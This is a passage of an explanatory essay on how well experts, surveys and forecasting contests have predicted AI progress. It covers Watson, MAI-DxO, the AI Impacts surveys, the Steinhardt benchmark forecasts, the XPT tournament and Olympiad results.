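For each *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson worked out what kind of answer it needed, searched a large store of text and listed candidate answers. Hundreds of programs then scored the evidence for each candidate. A statistical model trained by IBM on thousands of old clues with known answers combined the scores into a confidence estimate. Watson pressed the buzzer only if that estimate was high enough.

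The method suited the quiz because each clue has one short answer that somebody has usually written down. IBM's researchers found that about 95 percent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson also did not have to answer when its confidence score was low.

Choosing a cancer treatment differs from answering a Jeopardy! clue in almost every respect. The relevant information is scattered through a patient's record, in test results and abbreviated notes by several doctors. No article states the best treatment for that particular person, and specialists may disagree about it. IBM also had no equivalent of the past Jeopardy! clues with known answers, because nobody can look up what would have happened to a patient on a different drug. It used the invented cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering as a substitute.

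IBM's mistake was different from Hinton's. Hinton saw real progress on a task but wrongly inferred what would happen to the profession. IBM assumed from success at one task that its system could do another, which it could not. A forecaster who understood hospitals perfectly could have corrected Hinton's error, but IBM's system would still have lacked the ability it needed even if every hospital had quickly adopted it.

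### Microsoft's diagnosis study of 2026

The missing ability now exists, at least in evaluations. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented on the same day. It coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests, debating the possibilities and settling on a diagnosis while tracking what the tests would cost. Most earlier evaluations of medical AI gave the system all the facts at the start, but MAI-DxO had to decide what to find out.

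The hardest cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. Physicians without such references diagnosed 22 percent correctly, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On a separate set of emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

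The comparison depends a good deal on whether the doctors may use references. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians who had to work without references. With references, the ratio in the 2026 study is 2.3. It would probably shrink further against the specialists or teams who usually handle such cases in hospitals. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) notes that neither took part.

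Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, as Сизов also reports, and the panel arrangement added to it. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IBM had spent years adapting Watson to cancer with hand-made cases, whereas Microsoft could start from general-purpose models.

The study is strong evidence that AI can reason its way to a difficult diagnosis from a written case, but a simulation cannot measure effects on patients' health, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. A journal also chooses its cases because they are instructive and have a known answer. In a clinic, many patients have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that searches for rare diseases could harm them through unnecessary tests. The simulation also left out incomplete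 records, insurers, and doctors who trust the software too much, all of which had held back the tools in radiology.

Microsoft has arranged to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes describes the work as planned, but 박 reports that it has begun. The researchers will compare the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

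## Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Hinton and Musk spoke only for themselves, and the forecasters newspapers quote may not be typical of their field. The best record of what AI researchers in general expected comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. Grace asked researchers largely the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so readers can compare their forecasts with what happened and with later forecasts of the same events.

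### Who answered and what they expected

In 2016 Grace contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the results of the second survey. The third survey, in October 2023, added researchers from four more conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

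The main question in each survey was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Grace asked some respondents this question and asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents as a group thought each had a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of happening.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
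| Response rate | 21 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| HLMI, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These response rates are normal for large surveys of scientists. In 2023, people working in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average researcher, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Companies were building the largest models by then, so the survey may have missed some of the best-informed forecasters. But respondents' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive did not differ significantly by citation count.

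HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. The surveys also asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and many of these forecasts can now be scored. Each respondent saw only a few milestones. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

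### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Alexander scored the milestones in 2023 with the help of three judges. He counted six that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, and concluded that the researchers' forecasts were not biased in either direction. But his table lists eight that were late or overdue. Three were reached six months to a year after the median date, and five had still not been reached after that date had passed. Two more, winning at poker and writing a school history essay, were reached in the predicted year.

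The early and late milestones differ in kind. Five of the six early ones involved speech, programming or answering questions in words, and the sixth was building a three-dimensional scene from a video. Four of the five overdue ones involved games or robots:

- beating the best players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* (forecast for 2020)
- beating the best players of *Angry Birds*, a game in which players catapult birds at towers of blocks (2020)
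- beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice (2021)
- folding laundry (2021 or 2022)

The fifth was running a telephone banking service as well as human staff do. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, describes the same pattern, in which progress in language and programming came sooner than the researchers expected and progress in games and robotics came later. Open Philanthropy's Metaculus forecasts also tended to err in different directions on different subjects.

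The optimistic errors may be excusable. The question was whether a laboratory could succeed if it tried, and a leading laboratory has little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, even though the game has an annual AI contest. That excuse is weaker for laundry, which robotics companies have worked on for years. In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes, but it was much slower than a person, and the milestone requires the speed and quality of a typical clothing-store employee.

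Levermore (2023) scored the same list separately. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and judged that ten had arrived, though he thought any number from 7 to 15 was defensible. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, which suggests that the overall pace of the forecasts was about right.

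A Brier score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones but had no idea which would give each a probability of 9/32, or 28 percent. With ten arrivals, this person would score

(10 × (1 − 0.28)² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22.

The researchers therefore did hardly better than a forecaster who knew only the total. Levermore's method somewhat understates their accuracy, because he rounded many of their probabilities down. When he shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the original order contained some information.

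Alexander used the median answer from respondents who named a year for each probability. Grace and colleagues also included respondents who gave a probability for each year, and this version of the question tends to produce later dates. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

The finding of no overall bias in the 2016 survey depends on which average is used, and neither method has a track record that justifies choosing it. Alexander's method puts the school essay in 2023, which is when he judged that AI could write one, but Grace and colleagues put it in 2026. By their dates, at least eight milestones had come early by mid-2023 and only four were late, all involving games or laundry. Both methods show the contrast between language and games.

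### The 2022 forecasts

Respondents did much worse in the second survey, which closed on 3 August 2022. Alexander found that nine milestones had come before their new median predicted dates and none after. Eight of the nine came before the researchers' 90 percent intervals began.

The score of nine to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023. The intervals are better evidence, since respondents had given eight of these milestones less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon.

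Three of the nine milestones had already happened when Grace sent out the survey, but she kept them in so that the lists would match. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series in 2027. The 2016 respondents had said 2019. A few people in 2022 answered zero years, but others may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder.

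That excuse does not cover the next five, which the judges credited to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it just under four months after the survey closed, and the median respondents had put these five abilities between four and ten years away:

| Milestone | Expected wait in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 4 to 5 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 years |
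| Sort lists of numbers much longer than any seen in training | 5 years |
| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 9 years |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 10 years |

The ninth was the school essay, which the judges dated to 2023. A task counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could do the work within a year, so zero would have been a good answer for all six.

Three of the nine mistakes concern the past, and the rapid improvement of language models caused most of the others. The researchers also expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master the milestones and the order in which it did.

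### Platt's law in the data

Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys tests Platt's law, the idea that researchers always expect a milestone to be the same number of years away. If that were true, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas the dates would not have moved if researchers had a fixed year in mind for each milestone. Alexander found that the dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between the two.

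The changes varied widely around the median. Seven of the 32 dates moved later by six years or more, including the date for poker, which moved eight years later although the event had already taken place. Five dates moved earlier, including those for publishable theorems (by 29 years), success in the Putnam mathematics competition (24 years) and a best-selling novel (14 years).

A date that recedes is not always a sign of carelessness. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a breakthrough has the same chance *p* of coming in any year. The median wait is then

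ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*),

which does not depend on when the forecaster answers. If *p* is 13 percent, the wait is five years in 2016 and, if nothing has happened, still five years in 2022. For laundry or StarCraft, where six years had brought less than the researchers hoped, moving the date back was reasonable. It was not reasonable for answering questions, because GPT-3 had appeared in the meantime.

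The headline date for HLMI did not follow Platt's law, as it moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059 and described the expected wait as eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a separate 2019 survey to compare the answers of researchers who had also responded in 2016. Their HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened their expected wait, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

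### The list in late 2026

Alexander's scoring of the 2016 list left out what turned out to be its largest errors, because a forecast can be scored only once AI reaches the milestone or the forecast date passes. If AI reaches a milestone forecast for 2066 decades early, the forecast then counts as a very large underestimate of AI progress. Since Alexander's scoring, AI has reached two milestones decades before their forecast dates.

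The first milestone is for AI to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The median forecast for this milestone was 2051 in the 2016 survey. In the 2022 survey it was 2027, only two years too late.

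The second is mathematical research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew that points on a suitable grid give slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for every fixed δ > 0, the largest possible number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that for some δ, the number reaches or exceeds *n*^(1+δ) for arbitrarily large *n*.

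Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would prove theorems publishable in top journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 predicted 2037. Whether the unit distance result met this milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. The full wording requires a system that proves such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also generates the theorems to prove. The unit distance result was a single proof, and Erdős had posed the question. AI systems settled several other famous problems later in 2026, so the objection that the proofs are not routine is now much weaker, but the objection about generating theorems still stands. The milestone could therefore be considered unmet on a strict reading, but on a more generous one AI reached it in 2026, 40 years earlier than the 2016 forecast and 11 years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

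The result more closely fits a milestone that Grace added in 2023, which requires AI to solve a single long-standing problem in mathematics without further human help. A problem that had been open for 80 years is a fair example. Respondents expected AI to reach this milestone in 27 years, in 2050.

Here is the whole 2016 list by Alexander's medians, with those two results added:

| Milestones | Number | Compared with the 2016 medians |
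|---|---|---|
| Met by mid-2023 | 11 | 6 early, 2 on time, 3 late by a year or less |
| Overdue in mid-2023 | 5 | Late, whatever has happened since |
| Not met by mid-2023, due 2023 to 2025 | 3 | At most about a year early |
| Not met by mid-2023, due 2026 | 9 | At most three years early |
| Due after 2030 | 4 | Putnam 26 years early; theorems 40 years early on the generous reading; 2 undecided |

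The two undecided milestones are writing a best-selling novel and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. The twelve in the third and fourth rows include assembling any Lego set, outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres and composing a hit song. Because the judges had not seen AI do any of them by mid-2023, none of the forecasts for them can turn out to be a large underestimate of AI progress.

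Counting years exaggerates errors on distant forecasts, so proportions are a fairer measure. The Putnam result took about a quarter of the time that researchers had expected in 2016, and the unit distance proof took a fifth of the time they had expected for publishable theorems. They expected the Angry Birds milestone to take four years, but it had already taken seven when Alexander wrote. Measured this way, the underestimates of progress are still larger than the overestimates, though only in mathematics.

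Of the milestones that Alexander counted as unmet, only Angry Birds and StarCraft had 2022 medians before the end of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the researchers surveyed in 2022 were too optimistic about the others.

### How the 2023 survey moved the dates

The third survey took place fourteen months after the second, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two. The year by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the added venues gave similar answers, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

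Forecasts for separate tasks changed far less. Of the 32 milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average movement was one year, while the date for full automation moved by 48 years. A year's news seems unlikely to justify moving that date so much further than the dates for individual tasks. Respondents may have concluded that progress would speed up after the nearer milestones, or that AI had overcome some general obstacle. But each respondent saw only four tasks, so few can have worked out a date for HLMI from its components.

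The movement also looks smaller over a longer period. In 2016 researchers gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2025, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2027. Every major language model up to GPT-4 came out by the end of those seven years, yet the 10 percent date moved two years later, even as the 50 percent date moved earlier.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. That survey's forecast for HLMI predates all the reasoning models. Smaller panels have since answered similar questions.

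### How the wording changed the answers

In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, while those asked about the full automation of labour gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. Delays in deployment should not explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

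Grace and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the automation question, respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. The 2016 answers about AI researchers support this. Respondents put HLMI, which would include AI research, 45 years away, but the typical forecast for automating AI researchers' work was at least 80 years among respondents from each of Europe, Asia and North America.

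A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. In 2023, respondents who named the year with a 50 percent chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Levermore gives an example from 2016. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a Top 40 hit answered ten years, but others asked for the chance of it happening within ten years answered 27.5 percent.

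The published date of 2047 is therefore one of several that the same survey could support. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers on HLMI and full automation to get a median of 2073. Someone comparing the survey with a government report or an AI company's forecast can make researchers look bold or timid by choosing which survey question to use.

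Respondents also had little reason to think hard. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes. In 2023 Grace paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work, which raised the response rate, but nobody earned more for being right, as they could in a forecasting contest with prizes. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace defends the surveys as the informed guesses of people who know the technology, and calls the forecasts rough estimates rather than reliable predictions.

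The scorers also had to make judgments. Alexander's first table gives 2022 for transcribing speech and 2021 for reconstructing a scene from video, but his second lists both as unmet. If they count, the tally for the 2022 survey becomes eleven to zero. The judges were generous in deciding that ChatGPT met the milestone on explaining game moves, because the question covers any game that a machine plays well. ChatGPT could talk fluently about a move in Go, but it had no access to AlphaGo's reasons for choosing it. Both scorers also looked for public demonstrations, while the question was about feasibility. A laboratory may have been able to do something a year or more before the public saw it, so this method probably understates how slow the forecasts were.

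### Bias or shallow answers

The median forecasts also cluster at round numbers, which is a clue to how respondents arrived at them. In 2016, the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of the 32, including laundry, Lego, amateur-level translation, the Putnam competition and a convincing imitation of a Taylor Swift song. Some clustering is inevitable because people tend to answer in round numbers. But these five tasks have very little in common, and researchers who had studied each of them would be unlikely to give the same forecast for all five.

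Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard but not hopeless problem. Most of the evidence fits this. It would explain why the answers changed with the wording, why respondents ranked tasks poorly, and why they forecast events that had already happened. The usual forecast did shrink from ten years to five, so respondents had noticed that AI was speeding up. But they seem to have shortened their forecasts for almost everything, whether or not that kind of AI had improved.

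Continuity bias should make forecasts too slow in most fields, while shallow answers should make them too slow where progress is fast and too fast where it is slow. The 2016 forecasts fit the second pattern, with dates that were too late for programming and mathematics and too early for games and laundry. Shallow answers therefore explain the 2016 survey better than continuity bias does.

The 2022 survey is a harder case. Its respondents had seen GPT-3 and still predicted that abilities only months away would take four to ten years. All the errors that Alexander could score were in the direction of continuity bias, but most had the same cause, and he scored the forecasts too soon to find errors in the other direction. Thirteen of the milestones he counted as unmet have 2022 medians in 2027, including laundry, Lego and two Atari tasks. If most of the thirteen have been met by the end of that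 year, the case for continuity bias will be much stronger. If the robots and game-playing programs are late again, the 2022 respondents will have expected them too soon, as those of 2016 did.

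## Forecasting contests on language and mathematics benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

The researchers in Grace's surveys were not rewarded for accuracy, and many seem to have answered quickly. Forecasting contests are a stricter test, because the organisers reward accuracy and ask for probabilities across a range of outcomes. In two contests that began in 2021 and 2022, most participants still expected too little progress in language and mathematics, and too much in other fields. Forecasters with excellent records also did worse on AI than specialists did.

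### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. The forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, with more of the money going to the later dates.

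Such platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is an example. A forecaster who thinks an event has probability *p* but states *q* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*.

Two of the benchmarks test language models and two test computer vision:

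- **MATH** consists of 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics contests. A system must produce the answer itself, so guessing gains it almost nothing. A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 percent.
- **MMLU** covers 57 subjects, from school history to professional law and medicine. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent.
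- **Adversarial CIFAR-10** measures robustness. A system must classify small photographs after an attacker has made slight changes designed to fool it, as in the panda experiment that JASON reproduced.
- **Something Something v2** contains short videos of people handling objects. A system must identify the action, such as pushing something off a table.

The best system in August 2021 scored 6.9 percent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly bold and was not sure his own range would have included 50 percent. At least one person had told his research group, which created MATH, that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond existing systems.

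### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Position in the forecasters' distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 percent | 50.3 percent | Far into the upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1 percent | 67.5 percent | Far into the upper tail |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 percent | 66.6 percent | Low, but in a range they thought possible |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 percent | 75.3 percent | High, but in a range they thought possible |

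The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model, and almost matched the forecast for 2025. Google trained an existing model further on mathematical text and had it write out its solutions step by step. For each problem, Minerva produced many solutions and gave the final answer that came up most often. The only published MATH scores forecasters had seen in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did not write out steps or choose the most common of many answers.

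Google announced Minerva on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If it had waited until 1 July, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The size of their error in 2022 was therefore partly due to luck. But they had not expected a score of about 50 percent until 2025, so an announcement a day later would still have shown that they had underestimated progress.

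Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, ran into this limit. He thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that his 90 percent interval for MMLU would have included the result without the limit, but he was 90 percent sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, which faced no such limit and had a good record and a particular interest in AI. In its forecast for 2026, a MATH score of 50.3 percent was around the 75th percentile, so Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching by 2026 the score that Minerva reached in 2022.

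The forecasters could have used the record of earlier benchmarks to estimate the chance of a large jump. On LAMBADA, an older benchmark in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year. A forecaster who had collected such histories could still have thought 12.7 percent the most likely result for MATH, but would have had reason to give a large jump a much higher probability. The forecasters' main mistake was to make their range too narrow on a benchmark that few people had yet tried to beat.

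### The second year

After this result, on 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasons for them. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared his MATH and MMLU forecasts with those of Metaculus and Hypermind. He did not score the two vision benchmarks.

| Forecasters | MATH: result 69.6 percent | MMLU: result 86.4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 41st percentile of his forecast | 66th percentile of his forecast |
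| Metaculus | Similar, expecting slightly more progress | Similar, expecting slightly more progress |
| Hypermind | Inside a narrower range | Far above the predicted range |

Steinhardt judged Metaculus's forecasts slightly better than his own and Hypermind's the worst. Hypermind's forecasters had about four weeks longer than he did and could read his predictions. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, should already give 74.2 percent. A forecaster who entered both this contest and a later one suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores led less informed participants to forecast closer to those scores.

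Steinhardt's reasons can be checked too. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add, concluding that a gain of 14 was easy to imagine. The actual gain was 19.3 points. OpenAI's researchers reached 69.6 percent by adapting GPT-4, and Steinhardt's rough breakdown of the gain was:

- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data
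- 2 from more training data overall
- 8 from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, after discarding those with wrong answers
- minus 1 from using less specifically mathematical text

These add up to 18 points. He had foreseen most of them but forgotten that a new model would also train on more data. For MMLU, he correctly expected the gains to come mainly from larger general-purpose models. He was cautious about his success because it rested on only two questions.

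Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022, he thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but a year later specialists in a new tournament were doing better than the generalists. He attributed the difference partly to selection and partly to effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's specialists had written down numbers for a small reward.

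### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The experts specialised in various risks, and only some of them in AI.

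The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other about long-term dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. But the organisers also set many short-range questions, and by mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results:

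| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

For the three benchmarks, these probabilities are best read as the chance the experts gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. Even unbiased forecasters would average only about 50 percent on this measure, so the experts' average of 24.6 percent does not mean they were badly wrong.

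The experts' three benchmark figures add up to 0.899, and the superforecasters' add up to 0.366. If three numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that they add up to *s* or less is *s*³/6, for any *s* from 0 to 1. Under those assumptions, unbiased forecasters would have a total as low as the experts' about 12 percent of the time and one as low as the superforecasters' 0.8 percent of the time.

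Better language models raised all three scores, however, so the scores are not independent. If they amount to a single surprise, it is better to use the average, which is about 30 percent for the experts and 12 percent for the superforecasters. The benchmarks alone are therefore weak evidence that the experts were biased and moderate evidence that the superforecasters were.

In August 2023, Steinhardt expected the superforecasters' predictions to turn out worse than they did. He noted that Metaculus then gave a 25 percent chance that the 2024 result on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50 percent chance that the result on MMLU would. The institute's later figures of 9.3 and 7.2 percent put both results just below the 95th percentile.

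Metaculus users expected too much on one version of QuALITY, a benchmark on which another crowd was too cautious. elifland (2022) asked them in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* to predict the best score by January 2025 on the benchmark's harder questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. Their forecast was 80.6, but the result was 69.7.

### Olympiad gold

Superforecasters were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

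OpenAI's system was an experimental reasoning model that was not built only for mathematics. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who said the model worked under the same rules as the contestants. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, had no internet or other tools, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language.

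The medal depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Five solutions were just enough for gold, and a slightly different set of problems could have left both companies without it or made the result more informative. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system had missed gold by one point, although people had to translate the problems into a formal language first and the system needed up to three days for some of them.

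Luck of this sort can move the date by about a year, but it cannot explain a median forecast of 2035. One surprise would not prove bias, but the same forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of easier contest problems, and that repeated error is stronger evidence.

Forecasters who answered later came much closer. In December 2024 the median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, though only 15 people had taken part and the July systems were not public. For the informatics Olympiad, the equivalent programming contest, even late forecasts predicted gold slightly too late. The last median in Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (2022) was 28 November 2025, with half of the probability between March 2025 and December 2026. The question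 resolved on 3 February 2025, when OpenAI published results for its o3 reasoning model.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the no-change rule

The tournament's AI results are its best known, but they cover only some of the 38 questions. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

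Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did:

| Measure in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, per year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 60 and 32. Specialists in each field had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists' greater accuracy may therefore come as much from optimism about their own subject as from knowledge of it.

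The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extrapolated past trends. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancelled out. It did not beat trend extrapolation, but there is weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

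The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. For the unlikely events, the no-change rule gives a near-perfect answer without any knowledge of the subject. It would have failed badly on MATH, where it meant predicting that the best score would stay at its 2022 level. The result for all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence about which forecasting method works for AI.

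### Why the superforecasters did worse on AI

Forecasters who do well on short-range questions can learn habits that do not suit AI benchmarks. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a world with a 2 percent chance of a great catastrophe each year. The first catastrophe takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, a forecaster who correctly says 2 percent every year has a worse record than one who says zero. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a sound rule for many short-range questions, but people who learn it by practice may not notice when it stops applying.

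The tournament's discussion of training costs shows this habit clearly. The organisers asked how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run. Participants who forecast less than $40 million for 2024 argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that recent increases could not last and that large companies were cutting budgets. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, and its chief executive later put the cost at more than $100 million.

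The experts initially forecast much higher values for this spending than the superforecasters did. Discussion led the experts, who knew more about this question, to lower their forecasts, which made them less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

Many superforecasters also seem to have missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, less than five points above the score Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt suspects that some had run out of time. In the later stage, one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but these were still too low.

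The most important information for forecasting MMLU scores was not public. One forecaster withdrew from the question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Other participants had to predict a score for 2024 without knowing what an existing model could do, and forecasting skill could not have fully made up for that.

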